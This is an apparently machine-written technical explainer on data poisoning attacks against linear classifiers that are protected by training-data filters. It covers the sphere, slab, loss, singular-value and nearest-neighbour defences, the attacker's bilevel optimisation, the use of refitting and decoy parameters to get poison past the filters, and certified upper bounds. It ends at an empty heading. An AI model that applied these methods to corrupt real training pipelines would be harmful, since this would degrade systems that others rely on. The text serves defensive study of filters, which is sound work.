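# Data poisoning attacks against defences that restrict training data to a feasible set

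## How filtering defences decide which training points to accept

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. Many systems train on material that outsiders supply, such as e-mails that users report as spam, product reviews, and malware samples collected by decoy servers. An attacker who can contribute to this material, sometimes just by opening a user account, can add examples that make the model worse. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort these attacks by aim in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers. An indiscriminate attack raises the average error on ordinary test data. A targeted attack causes mistakes on particular inputs. A backdoor attack trains the model to give an answer the attacker has chosen when an input contains a certain pattern, such as a small patch in an image.

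A sanitisation defence, or filter, is a rule that discards suspicious training points before training begins. The usual argument for filtering, which Cinà and colleagues set out, is that poison identical to honest data would produce the same model as honest data, so harmful poison must differ in some way that a rule can look for. This is right, but it doesn't establish how large the difference has to be, or in what respect. Any filter accepts some region of possible points, and an attacker who knows the rule can search that region for harmful ones. How much harm those points can do depends on the region's shape, and therefore on the rule.

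### Linear classifiers and their training

The setting is easiest to describe for binary linear classification, where each example is a pair (x, y). The vector x holds d numbers called features, such as the count of each word in an e-mail. The label y is +1 or −1, for example +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The model is a vector θ of d weights, and it predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx. Its 0-1 test error is the share of test points it misclassifies.

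The 0-1 error is hard to minimise directly because a slight change in the weights usually alters no prediction, so the trainer can't tell which direction would reduce the error. Trainers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the error. The support vector machine (SVM), the model in most of the experiments on filters described here, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). The product yθᵀx, known as the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is 0 for a point with a margin of 1 or more, 0.5 for a point with a margin of 0.5, and 4 for a misclassified point with a margin of −3.

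Regularised training picks the θ that minimises (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus the average hinge loss over the training set. The first term penalises large weights, and the constant λ sets how heavily. The hinge loss grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, so one extreme point can strongly affect the trained model. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that when a defender trains on all the data, a single poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily.

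### What the attacker and the defender can do

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees the n clean training points and the test set, and knows the defender's training procedure. The attacker then adds εn poisoned points, choosing the features and label of each. The poisoned fraction ε is measured relative to the number of clean points, so with 4,137 clean e-mails and ε = 3%, the attacker adds about 124. The defender receives the combined data without knowing which points are poisoned, fits a filter to all of it, discards the points that fail, and trains on the rest. The attacker tries to maximise the 0-1 test error, and the defender tries to minimise it. The attack is indiscriminate because the test points come from the same distribution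 as the clean training points.

The attacker in this game can add points but cannot alter or delete existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that real systems constantly take in new reviews, insurance claims and user feedback, whereas an attacker would have to break into the system to change old records.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge need more justification than assumptions about its powers. Steinhardt and colleagues justify them partly by Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 maxim from cryptography that security should not rest on secrecy, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details of a system. For knowledge of the test set, Koh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a fake-news classifier to pass every page from a certain website as real news. That person has chosen the test set and so knows it, while the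 defender does not. However, the example fits targeted attacks better than indiscriminate ones. There is no particular reason to expect an attacker who only wants to raise average error to know the exact test points, and such an attacker would more plausibly have only a similar sample.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge favours the attacker. If a filter withstands the best attack available under this assumption, it also withstands less informed attackers with the same budget. If it fails, the defender loses that assurance, but the failure doesn't show how well an attacker with partial knowledge would do. Cinà and colleagues recommend full-knowledge attacks for evaluating defences and, in the same survey, call for threat models that restrict what the attacker knows and how much data it controls.

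Koh and colleagues also assume that datasets are too large for people to inspect, which helps the attacker because only automatic statistical rules screen the data. A human reader would notice a poisoned e-mail whose word counts no grammatical sentence could produce, but the rules they study would accept it if the counts are valid numbers and the score is low enough.

### The feasible set

Every filter in this family works by scoring. A score function s_β(x, y) assigns each point a number that is larger the more anomalous the point is. The subscript β stands for the filter parameters, the quantities that the filter estimates from data, such as the average position of each class. The defender then goes through four steps:

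1. Estimate β from the combined clean and poisoned data.
2. Form the feasible set F_β = {(x, y) : s_β(x, y) < τ_y}, where τ_y is a threshold for class y.
3. Discard every training point outside F_β.
4. Train the classifier, with regularisation, on the points that are left.

The feasible set contains all the points that the filter would accept, whether or not anyone has submitted them. Membership depends on a point's label as well as its features, so the filter may accept an e-mail labelled as spam but reject the same e-mail labelled as legitimate. Points must also follow the basic rules of the data format, so a point with a negative word count is excluded whatever its score.

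Defenders usually set the threshold by choosing what share of each class to discard. Koh and colleagues remove the 5% of each class with the highest scores, in experiments where the poisoned fraction is at most 3%. Steinhardt and colleagues set a much stricter threshold, at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which removes about 30% of clean points. Such a threshold discards the same share of the data even when there is no attack, and it also limits how much poison the filter can remove. If the attacker spreads 3% poison evenly over two classes, a 5% cut is large enough to remove all of it, and any poison that survives does so because clean points scored higher.

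The source of β matters as much as the form of the score. An oracle filter uses the true class centroids, the average positions of the two classes in the underlying distribution, so poison cannot change β. Nobody can build such a filter in practice, but Steinhardt and colleagues use it as a benchmark because if it lets damaging poison through, there is little reason to trust a realistic one. A data-dependent filter estimates β from data that include the poison, as in step 1 above. The attacker can therefore shift the feasible set, but must allow for refitting, in which the filter estimates β again each time the poison changes.

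Defenders can also use outside knowledge. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning training data, groups existing filters by their assumptions. Some rely on the class labels of the whole training set, while others compare the training set with examples verified as clean. Filters based on class centroids belong to the first group because they use each point's label to decide which centroid it should be near, but the attacker chooses the labels of the poisoned points.

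### Five filters

Koh and colleagues test their attacks against five filters, which they chose to cover the common approaches to anomaly detection. In the formulas below, μ₊ and μ₋ are the centroids of the two classes, and μ_y is the centroid of the class given by the point's label.

The **sphere** defence scores each point by its distance from its class centroid, s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖₂. Koh and colleagues call this the L2 defence. It catches points that lie far from the centroid in any direction, such as an e-mail that repeats one word thousands of times. However, it weights all directions equally, including the many that don't help tell the classes apart.

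The **slab** filter scores each point by its displacement from its class centroid, measured only along the line joining the two centroids, s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)|. It catches points that are too far from their class centroid along that line, especially mislabelled points.

An invented example shows why a defender might want both filters. Suppose the data have 784 features, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1, and the two centroids are 5 units apart. A typical honest point is then about 28 units (the square root of 784) from its own centroid. A poisoned point labelled +1 but placed exactly on the centroid of the −1 class has a sphere score of only 5, lower than almost any honest point, so the sphere filter accepts it. Its slab score is 25. Only about one honest point in twenty has a slab score above 10, so a slab filter that removes the highest-scoring 5%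 of points removes the poisoned point. The slab filter fails in the opposite case, when a poisoned point is far from its centroid at right angles to the line between the centroids, because distance in that direction does not change the slab score. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore accept only points that pass both filters.

The **loss filter** first trains a model on all the uncleaned data, then scores each point by its loss under that model: s(x, y) = ℓ(β; x, y), where β is the weight vector of this preliminary model and ℓ is the training loss. It removes points that the model fits badly. For a linear model, this resembles the slab filter, except that training, rather than the centroids, determines the direction used to score points. With the hinge loss, a point far on the correct side of the boundary has zero loss, so the loss filter always keeps it, while the slab filter discards points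 that are too far along in either direction. Because the preliminary model also trains on the poison, poisoned points that pull the model towards themselves lower their own scores.

**Singular-value (SVD).** Honest data often vary in far fewer directions than they have features. A singular-value decomposition finds the k directions that best reproduce the data, and the score is the length of the part of a point that those directions cannot reproduce: s(x, y) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖₂, where the columns of V are the k directions and I is the identity matrix. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest k that leaves about 5% of the total squared length unexplained. The filter catches unusual combinations of features, such as words that rarely occur in the same e-mail. The score does not depend on the label, so an ordinary e-mail with the wrong label passes the filter.

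The **nearest-neighbour (k-NN)** defence scores each point by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the combined clean and poisoned data, with k = 5. It catches isolated points, even those only moderately far from the centroid. Because a point's neighbours may themselves be poisoned, the defence is vulnerable to concentrated attacks, which place their poisoned points at a few locations.

The parameters β of these five filters differ greatly. For the sphere and slab filters, β is a pair of averages, which a small amount of poison can hardly move so long as each class is well clustered and the sphere filter removes the most distant points. For the nearest-neighbour filter, β is the entire dataset, and a handful of added points can completely change the scores around them. On this basis, Koh and colleagues class the sphere and slab filters as less sensitive to poison and the nearest-neighbour,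 loss and singular-value filters as more sensitive, though they describe the division as intuitive, not rigorous. They test an attack against each filter separately and count it as a success only if it substantially raises test error against all five. This is a demanding standard for a single set of poisoned points, but a defender who applied all five filters at once would be harder to attack, because the feasible set would be the overlap of the five.

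### Four benchmark datasets

Both studies use the same four binary classification tasks. The clean error in the table is the 0-1 test error that Koh and colleagues measured for an SVM trained without poisoned data.

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Test points | Features | Clean error | Permitted feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% | Between 0 and 1 |
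| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% | Any real number |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate e-mail | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% | Whole numbers, 0 or more |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | Whole numbers, 0 or more |

MNIST-1-7 has many more training points than features, Dogfish and Enron have roughly comparable numbers of each, and IMDB has far more features than points. When features are plentiful relative to data, a model can overfit, which gives the attacker something extra to exploit. (For Enron, Steinhardt and colleagues give the number of features as 5,166.)

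Koh and Liang (2017) introduced the Dogfish dataset in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using 900 training images per class from ImageNet. Its features are the outputs of Inception v3, a neural network already trained on images, and the attacker may set them to any real values. A real attacker would have to find a photograph that produces those values, and such a photograph may not exist, so results on Dogfish somewhat overstate what an attacker could do. The text datasets are stricter because each feature counts how often a word appears, so its value must be a whole number.

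Enron also shows a limit of removing a fixed share of each class. About 30% of its training e-mails, roughly 1,240, are spam. If the attacker labels all 124 poisoned e-mails as spam, the spam class grows to about 1,365, and a 5% cut removes 68 e-mails from it. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned e-mail for removal ahead of every honest one would leave 56 poisoned e-mails in the training set.

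### Where the two ideas came from

Poisoning attacks and the filters against them developed separately, both within computer security. Cinà and colleagues trace the first indiscriminate poisoning attacks to 2006 and the first sanitisation defences to 2008 and 2009. *Casting out Demons*, published in 2008 by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, describes a filter for sensors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat it as normal. The researchers cut 300 hours of traffic into short slices and trained a small model on each. These models then voted on every packet in a further batch of training traffic, and the filter dropped packets that too many models classified as abnormal. With three-hour slices, one sensor that had detected none of the attacks in the test traffic detected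 all of them after filtering. The method relied on each attack appearing in only a few slices. When the researchers planted the same attack packet in every slice, detection on one of their three servers fell from 100% to about 29%.

Four years later Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that had no filter. They copied a training point, flipped its label, and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the hinge loss on a validation set, retraining the SVM as they went. On pairs of handwritten digits, with only 100 training examples, one such point raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20% in the runs they display. With a linear SVM, the damage kept growing as the point moved away from the data, so they had to limit how far it could go. A filter sets such a limit using the data. Steinhardt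 and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2017 by making the feasible set a constraint in the attacker's optimisation problem.

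## The attacker's optimisation problem and the assumptions that make it solvable

In 2018 Koh and colleagues wrote out the attacker's problem in full, with the filter as part of it. Call the clean training points D_c, the poisoned points D_p and the test set D_test, and let B stand for the procedure that fits the filter parameters to a dataset. The attacker has to

- choose D_p to maximise L₀₋₁(θ̂; D_test), the 0-1 test error of the trained model θ̂,
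- using |D_p| = ε|D_c| poisoned points,
- where β = B(D_c ∪ D_p),
- and θ̂ is the θ that minimises the regularised training loss on (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F_β, the points that the filter accepts.

The attacker controls only D_p, but D_p affects the test error in several ways. Poisoned points that pass the filter influence the trained model. All the poisoned points, including those that fail, shift β and so change where the attacker can safely place the others. A shifted filter may also discard different clean points, which changes the model again. To find out exactly what a small change to one poisoned point would do, the attacker has to refit the filter, apply it and retrain the model. The attacker must choose about 634,000 values on the Enron spam data (124 poisoned e-mails with 5,116 word counts each) and about 67 million for a 3% attack on the IMDB reviews.

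### Why an exact solution is out of reach

This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's maximisation contains the defender's minimisation. With the loss filter, β is also a trained model, which adds a third optimisation.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear programs, a result that *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) says Robert Jeroslow was the first to prove. NP-hard means that a fast method for solving every such problem would also solve every problem in NP, a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method. Training an SVM is a quadratic program, and *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a 1991 paper by Jonathan Bard for NP-hardness when the upper level is linear and the lower level is quadratic. Koh and colleagues cite the same paper as their reason for using approximations. *Geometric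 and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024), by Bolte, Lê and colleagues, proves that allowing arbitrary polynomials at both levels puts the problem one step above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty.

These theorems concern the worst instance in a broad class, so they don't prove that the best attack on Enron in particular is hard to find. In general bilevel problems, even checking a proposed solution can be hard. With an SVM, the attacker can easily check the effect of a proposed attack by running the filter, training the SVM and counting the errors, and the hard part is finding the best attack.

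A well-behaved defender does not make that search easy. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a case with no filter at all, where the attacker fixes the labels in advance and chooses features between 0 and 1. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), a smooth relative of the hinge loss. With regularisation, the defender's problem has exactly one solution, the θ at which the gradient of the training loss is zero. The attacker can therefore replace the inner minimisation with an equation. In the notation used here, with N training points in total, it is

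λθ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ σ(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ) xᵢ, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Some of the xᵢ are the poisoned points, so the equation contains products of unknown features and unknown weights. Two pairs of attack and model can both satisfy it while the pair halfway between them does not. The problem is therefore nonconvex, and a method that improves the attack in small steps can stop at a local maximum with no sign that a better attack exists. Costa and colleagues find it difficult to certify that an attack is the best possible, even after a reformulation that leaves these products as the only nonconvex part.

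Replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions makes local search practical. Mei and Zhu did this for a broad family of models in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015). Their method moves the training data a small step in the direction that most helps the attacker, retrains the model and repeats. It requires a convex training problem and data that can change continuously, so it can adjust feature values but cannot choose labels. In one experiment on 1,600 wines, they altered the features to make an SVM treat alcohol content as the main sign of quality. They measured how much each attack changed the data, and the optimised attack reached its target with an effort of 370, against 515 for a simpler attack that moved each point separately. Their method penalises large changes, but this doesn't guarantee that a filter will accept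 the altered data, whereas Koh and colleagues make acceptance a constraint.

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that an attacker can avoid computationally intensive bilevel optimisation when the target model is linear. If so, the difficulty of solving the bilevel problem exactly does little to protect a linear model.

### Assuming that the filter discards no clean points

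Koh and colleagues make two approximations. They assume that the filter discards no clean points, and they replace the 0-1 test error with a convex surrogate, the average hinge loss on the test set. The attacker then has to

- choose D_p to maximise L(θ̂; D_test), the surrogate test loss,
- with |D_p| = ε|D_c| and D_p ⊆ F_β, so that every poisoned point passes,
- where β = B(D_c ∪ D_p),
- and θ̂ minimises the regularised training loss on all of D_c ∪ D_p.

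One simplifying assumption is that the filter limits where the poison can go but does not change which clean points the defender trains on. The training loss then changes smoothly as the poison moves, provided the loss function is smooth. Without the assumption, a tiny movement of the poison could push a clean point over the filter's threshold, and the training loss would jump as that point dropped out. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) likewise assumes that the defender trains on every point in the feasible set, on the grounds that a defender with no prior knowledge of an attack would not discard any.

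The assumption is false for the filters that Koh and colleagues test, which discard 5% of each class. When all 124 poisoned Enron e-mails pass, the filter removes about 213 clean ones, which is more than the attacker adds. This does not invalidate the reported error rates, because the researchers run the real filter when they evaluate an attack. However, the attacker plans against a slightly different model from the one the defender will train.

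Koh and colleagues note that the assumption favours the defender, because a clever attacker might place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean points. Their definitions allow this, but they don't pursue it. They also argue that a single extreme point can't move a class centroid very far, since the sphere filter would discard it. But in the procedure they define, the defender computes the centroids before discarding any points, so the extreme point has already moved the centroid by the time the filter is applied.

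An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a class has 1,000 clean points on a line, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker adds one point at 10,000. The mean moves to about 10. A 5% cut then removes the added point and the 49 clean points furthest to the left, and the filter accepts points from about −1.6 to 21.6. After losing one point, the attacker can place others about ten times as far out as before. The simplified problem excludes this tactic because it requires every poisoned point to pass the filter. A defender could block it by discarding the most extreme points and recomputing the centroids, or by using a median. Limits on feature values also help. Pixels restricted to values between 0 and 1 leave little room for such an extreme point, but word counts have no upper limit.

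### Replacing test error with a convex surrogate

The attacker, like a trainer, needs a surrogate for the 0-1 error because a small change in the model usually leaves that error unchanged. The hinge loss changes whenever a test point's margin moves below 1, which makes local search possible. The attacker's problem is still not convex, because the attacker maximises the kind of convex function that the defender minimises, and the model's weights depend on the poison in a complicated way.

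Hinge loss and error can also disagree. Suppose that a test set has 100 points and that all of them have a margin of at least 1, and hence zero loss, except where stated:

| Test points with a loss | Total hinge loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One with margin −10 | 11 | 1 |
| Ten with margin −0.1 | 10 × 1.1 = 11 | 10 |
| All 100 with margin 0.01 | 100 × 0.99 = 99 | 0 |

The first two cases are equally good for an attacker who maximises hinge loss, although one causes ten times as many errors as the other. The third has nine times the loss of either but no errors. Loss and error count can differ this much because the hinge loss has the same slope at every margin below 1. Moving a misclassified point from a margin of −10 to −11 raises the loss as much as moving a correctly classified point from 0.5 to −0.5, but only the second move adds an error.

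*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument in the context of attacks that alter an input at test time. Common surrogate losses are upper bounds on the error, so a defender who lowers the surrogate also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error unchanged. In a version of their example with ten classes, a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. The prediction is right, but the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability) is about 2.2. If the model instead gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore chooses the first outcome and fails to cause an error.

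A recommended objective for test-time attacks is to maximise the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the right one's, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. This works because the attacker can treat each input separately. It doesn't carry over directly to indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker wants one trained model to misclassify as many test points as possible, and a change that causes an error on one point may correct an error on another.

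Using the surrogate to search for attacks can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, since researchers may overlook attacks that cause more errors. The surrogate is safer as a basis for guarantees, because if no attack can raise the average hinge loss above 0.05, no attack can raise the 0-1 error above 5%. To obtain such guarantees, Steinhardt and colleagues also replace test loss with training loss. Koh and colleagues somewhat reduce the mismatch between the surrogate and 0-1 error by trying several step sizes for their gradient attack and keeping the one that performs best on the test set. They report their results as 0-1 error.

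### Smoothing the hinge loss

Even with a surrogate, a gradient method has to estimate how the trained model's weights will change when a poisoned point moves. This depends on the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. The lower the curvature, the more the weights must change to offset the change in the poisoned point's gradient.

The hinge loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a margin of 1, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. A calculation based on this curvature treats the regularisation term as the only limit on how far the poison moves the weights, but in a trained SVM, points exactly at the corner can also hold the decision boundary in place. Poisoned points with a margin above 1 have zero, flat loss, so moving them slightly has no effect on the weights, as Mei and Zhu observe,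 and the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to move them. Koh and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were a very poor guide and that the search easily got stuck.

Following earlier work by Koh and Liang, they compute gradients with a smoothed hinge loss instead:

ℓ_smooth(θ; x, y) = δ log(1 + exp((1 − yθᵀx)/δ)).

The small constant δ sets how much the corner is rounded. With δ = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.069 at a margin of 1, where the hinge loss is 0. At margins of 0.5 and 1.5 the two differ by less than 0.001. As δ shrinks, the smoothed loss approaches the hinge loss, but its curvature is concentrated in a narrower band around the corner, so fewer points contribute to the estimate and the original problem returns. If δ is too large, the attacker optimises against a noticeably different loss. At δ = 1 the smoothed loss is the logistic loss shifted by one unit of margin.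 The defender still trains with the ordinary hinge loss, so a poor choice of δ weakens the attack without affecting how researchers measure it.

### Alternating between the poison and the filter

One circular dependence remains in the simplified problem. The poison must lie inside the feasible set, and the feasible set depends on the poison. Koh and colleagues deal with this by holding one fixed while they update the other:

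1. Fit the filter parameters β on the clean data alone.
2. Hold β fixed and search inside F_β for the poisoned points that maximise the surrogate test loss.
3. Refit β on the clean data together with the new poisoned points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the poisoned points stop changing.

The 2018 pseudocode differs at step 3, where its last line refits β on the poisoned points alone. This must be a mistake, because the problem statement and the surrounding text both describe fitting the filter on clean and poisoned data together, as the defender does.

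If the current poison points remain in the feasible set after refitting, the next search can start from them and need never end with a lower surrogate loss than it began with. If they don't, the attacker has to move them back inside the set and may lose earlier gains. Even when the points stay feasible, the method can settle on an attack that is only locally optimal, because step 2 is still a bilevel problem.

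A one-dimensional illustration shows how the poison and the filter settle down together. Suppose the clean points of one class have mean 0, and the filter accepts any point within a fixed distance r of the class mean. The attacker wants to pull the class to the right and always puts all the poison at the right-hand edge of the accepted region. Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points in this class. If the mean is currently μ, the edge is at μ + r, and refitting gives a new mean of

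μ_new = ε(μ + r)/(1 + ε).

The mean stops moving when μ_new = μ, which happens at μ = εr. With r = 2, the numbers are as follows:

| | ε = 3% | ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean after one refit | 0.058 | 0.46 |
| Mean after two refits | 0.060 | 0.57 |
| Mean after three refits | 0.060 | 0.59 |
| Final mean, εr | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Final position of the poison | 2.06 | 2.6 |

At 3%, the whole procedure moves the poison from 2 to 2.06, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first refit. Attackers with small budgets can therefore often fit the filter once on clean data and skip the refitting. Koh and colleagues do this in most of their experiments, after measuring only a small gain from refitting. At 30%, the gain is ten times as large. However, the relevant fraction is the one within the class, which can be well above the fraction of the whole training set. If an attacker labels all 124 poisoned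 Enron e-mails as spam, there is one for every ten clean spam e-mails, and the same formula gives a shift of 0.2.

In this illustration, following the printed pseudocode literally would move the mean onto the poison at every refit. The poison would move to 2, then 4, then 6, without limit, and a filter fitted on all the data would reject it.

The illustration also shows that ignoring discarded clean points is more reasonable when the attack is small. Suppose the clean points follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A filter centred on 0 with r = 2 discards about 5% of them, equally from both sides. Once a 30% attack has moved the centre to 0.6, the filter accepts points between −1.4 and 2.6, so it discards about 8% of the clean points from the left and fewer than 1% from the right. The surviving clean points have a mean of about 0.15 instead of 0, which helps the attacker further.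 Under a 3% attack, their mean is only about 0.01, so ignoring the discarded points does little harm.

### Filters that move too much

Refitting works for the sphere and slab filters because accepted poison hardly moves the class centroids when ε is small. Other filters change too much between rounds. For example, the nearest-neighbour filter rejects points in any empty region when it is fitted on clean data alone. Half a dozen identical poisoned points would make a location there acceptable, but step 2 never considers it because the old filter rejects it. In their gradient attack, Koh and colleagues constrain the poison only by the sphere and slab filters and the limits on feature values. They rely on placing the poison at a few locations to get it past the other three filters.

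The loss filter causes a more basic problem. A successful attack greatly changes the model trained on the poisoned data, and therefore the filter's feasible set, but the alternating method is unlikely to produce such a large change. Suppose the current model misclassifies fewer than 5% of the training points in each class. Correctly classified points have a hinge loss of at most 1, so a filter that removes the worst 5% has a threshold no higher than 1. It therefore accepts only poisoned points that the current model already classifies correctly. Training on these points hardly changes the model, so the next round starts with almost the same model and feasible set.

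This can happen even when a strong attack exists. A badly wrong model may fit its poisoned points well, and a loss filter trained on those points will then accept them. But the same points have a high loss under the clean model, so an attacker who starts from that model and refits in small steps cannot reach them through points the filter allows. An attacker can instead choose decoy parameters, a bad model picked in advance for the defender to learn, and require the poison to have low loss under that model from the start.

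## The 2017 study that bounded the damage under sphere and slab filters

A defender can test a filter against every published attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a certificate, a computed upper bound on the damage that any attack in a stated class can do. Their class contains every way of adding εn points to the data of a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier. Finding the exact worst case would require solving the bilevel problem, so they used one inequality and two approximations to replace it with an easier problem whose answer should be at least as large.

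### From test loss to training loss in three steps

Let L(θ; D) be the average hinge loss of model θ on a dataset D, and let θ̂ be the model the defender ends up with. D_p now contains only poisoned points that pass the filter.

1. Replace the test loss with the loss on the clean training data: L(θ̂; D_test) ≈ L(θ̂; D_c).
2. Add the loss on the poison: L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ L(θ̂; D_c) + ε L(θ̂; D_p).
3. Replace θ̂ with θ̃, the model that the defender would have trained if the filter had kept every clean point.

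The first step is an approximation, and it fails if the model overfits. To limit overfitting, Steinhardt and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at a constant ρ. A standard theorem then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the two losses differ by at most ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/2n)) for every permitted θ at once, where R is the greatest length a feature vector can have. The guarantee has to cover every θ because the attacker influences which one the defender learns. But the guarantee is loose. With ρ = 1, R = 10, 95% probability and the 13,007 training points of MNIST-1-7, the formula allows a difference of 0.28, which is larger than the bounds the study reports for that dataset. In practice, the first step therefore relies on the expectation that a regularised model behaves similarly on both sets.

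That expectation can be wrong for small datasets with many features. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues poisoned Dogfish without a filter, using attacks that had access to the test data. With 3% poison, the error was 31.8% on the test set but only 6.5% on the clean training set.

The second step always holds because the hinge loss is never negative. It overstates the damage only slightly when the model fits the poisoned points, since the added term is then close to zero.

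The third step assumes, as in the attacker's simplified problem, that the filter discards no clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues expect this assumption to matter little as long as the filter isn't too aggressive, but their own thresholds discard about 30% of the clean data, so it is somewhat questionable in their experiments.

After these steps the attacker's best result is

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of [L(θ; D_c) + ε L(θ; D_p)].

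In the bilevel problem, the attacker maximises the test loss while the defender minimises the training loss. In M, the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises, which makes the problem far easier to solve.

But M can be large even when no attack does any harm. Suppose each clean point has a single feature equal to its label, so that a model with weight 1 has zero loss, and the filter accepts points up to 9 units on the wrong side, such as a point labelled +1 with a feature of −9. Poison at that point has a loss of 10, and at ε = 3% it adds 0.3 to the combined loss. Lowering the weight by 0.1 would reduce the poison's contribution by 0.027 but add 0.1 to the loss on the clean data. The trained model therefore stays at weight 1 and makes no mistakes on clean data, although M is 0.3. To flip this model's predictions with 3% poison, the attacker would need a filter that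 accepts points more than 33 units on the wrong side.

The same weakness affects attackers who use M as their objective. Koh and colleagues point out that at low ε such an attacker may choose poison that the model never fits, so the clean loss stays low. They later corrected this with decoy parameters.

### Letting the attacker move second

In M, the attacker commits to the poisoned data and the defender then chooses the best model for that data. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order: the defender commits to θ first and the attacker responds. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the reversal cannot lower the value. Orabona (2019) proves this in two lines for any function of two variables in the textbook *Online Learning*. The new value is therefore an upper bound on M.

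The reversal greatly simplifies the attacker's part. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point contributes its own loss and nothing else, so the attacker can do no better than to submit εn copies of the accepted point with the highest loss. The upper bound becomes the minimum over θ of

U(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + ε max over (x, y) ∈ F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

Every θ gives a valid upper bound, so the defender only has to look for a low one. U is convex in θ for any feasible set, even one made of separate points, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. Local search can therefore find its minimum.

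An upper bound is more useful if it is close to M. Orabona gives an example in which reversing the order changes the value. A minimiser picks x between −1 and 1 to make (x − y)² as small as possible, and a maximiser picks y in the same range to make it as large as possible. If the minimiser goes first, its best choice is x = 0 and the value is 1. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser matches y and the value is 0. But if the maximiser can split its choice, half at −1 and half at 1, the minimiser's best reply is still x = 0, the average loss is 1, and the order no longer matters. An attacker with many poisoned points can split them in the same way, so reversing the order barely changes the value when the attack is large enough.

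### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To minimise U, Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm, a method for making a series of choices against an opponent. It starts at θ = 0 and runs for εn rounds, one for each poisoned point:

1. Find the accepted point with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to the candidate attack.
2. Compute U(θ), and keep the value if it is the lowest so far.
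3. Move θ in the direction that reduces the loss on the clean data plus ε times the loss on the new point. If θ becomes longer than ρ, scale it back.

The lowest value recorded, U*, is the upper bound on M. The same run also gives a lower bound, because the collected points are a real attack. This lower bound is the combined loss of a model trained on those points together with the clean data.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on regret. Orabona defines regret as the learner's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of a fixed choice, usually the best one in hindsight. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret falls to zero or below as the rounds continue, however the opponent plays.

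Here the learner's loss in round t is f_t(θ) = L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t), where (x_t, y_t) is the point found in that round. Since that point is the worst one for the current θ, the loss the learner actually suffers is U(θ). Its average loss is therefore an average of upper bounds, and U* is no larger than this average. The best fixed θ in hindsight minimises the average of the f_t. After εn rounds that average is exactly the combined loss on the clean data and the collected poison, so its minimum is the lower bound. Subtracting one from the other gives

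U* − (lower bound) ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

With a suitable step size, the algorithm's average regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. The algorithm runs for about 3,900 rounds in a 30% attack on MNIST-1-7 and about 390 in a 3% attack, so the guarantee is stronger for larger attacks and larger datasets. The guarantee covers only the gap around M. Running more rounds does not reduce the distance between M and the true worst test loss, which depends on the three earlier steps.

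### Results with an oracle filter

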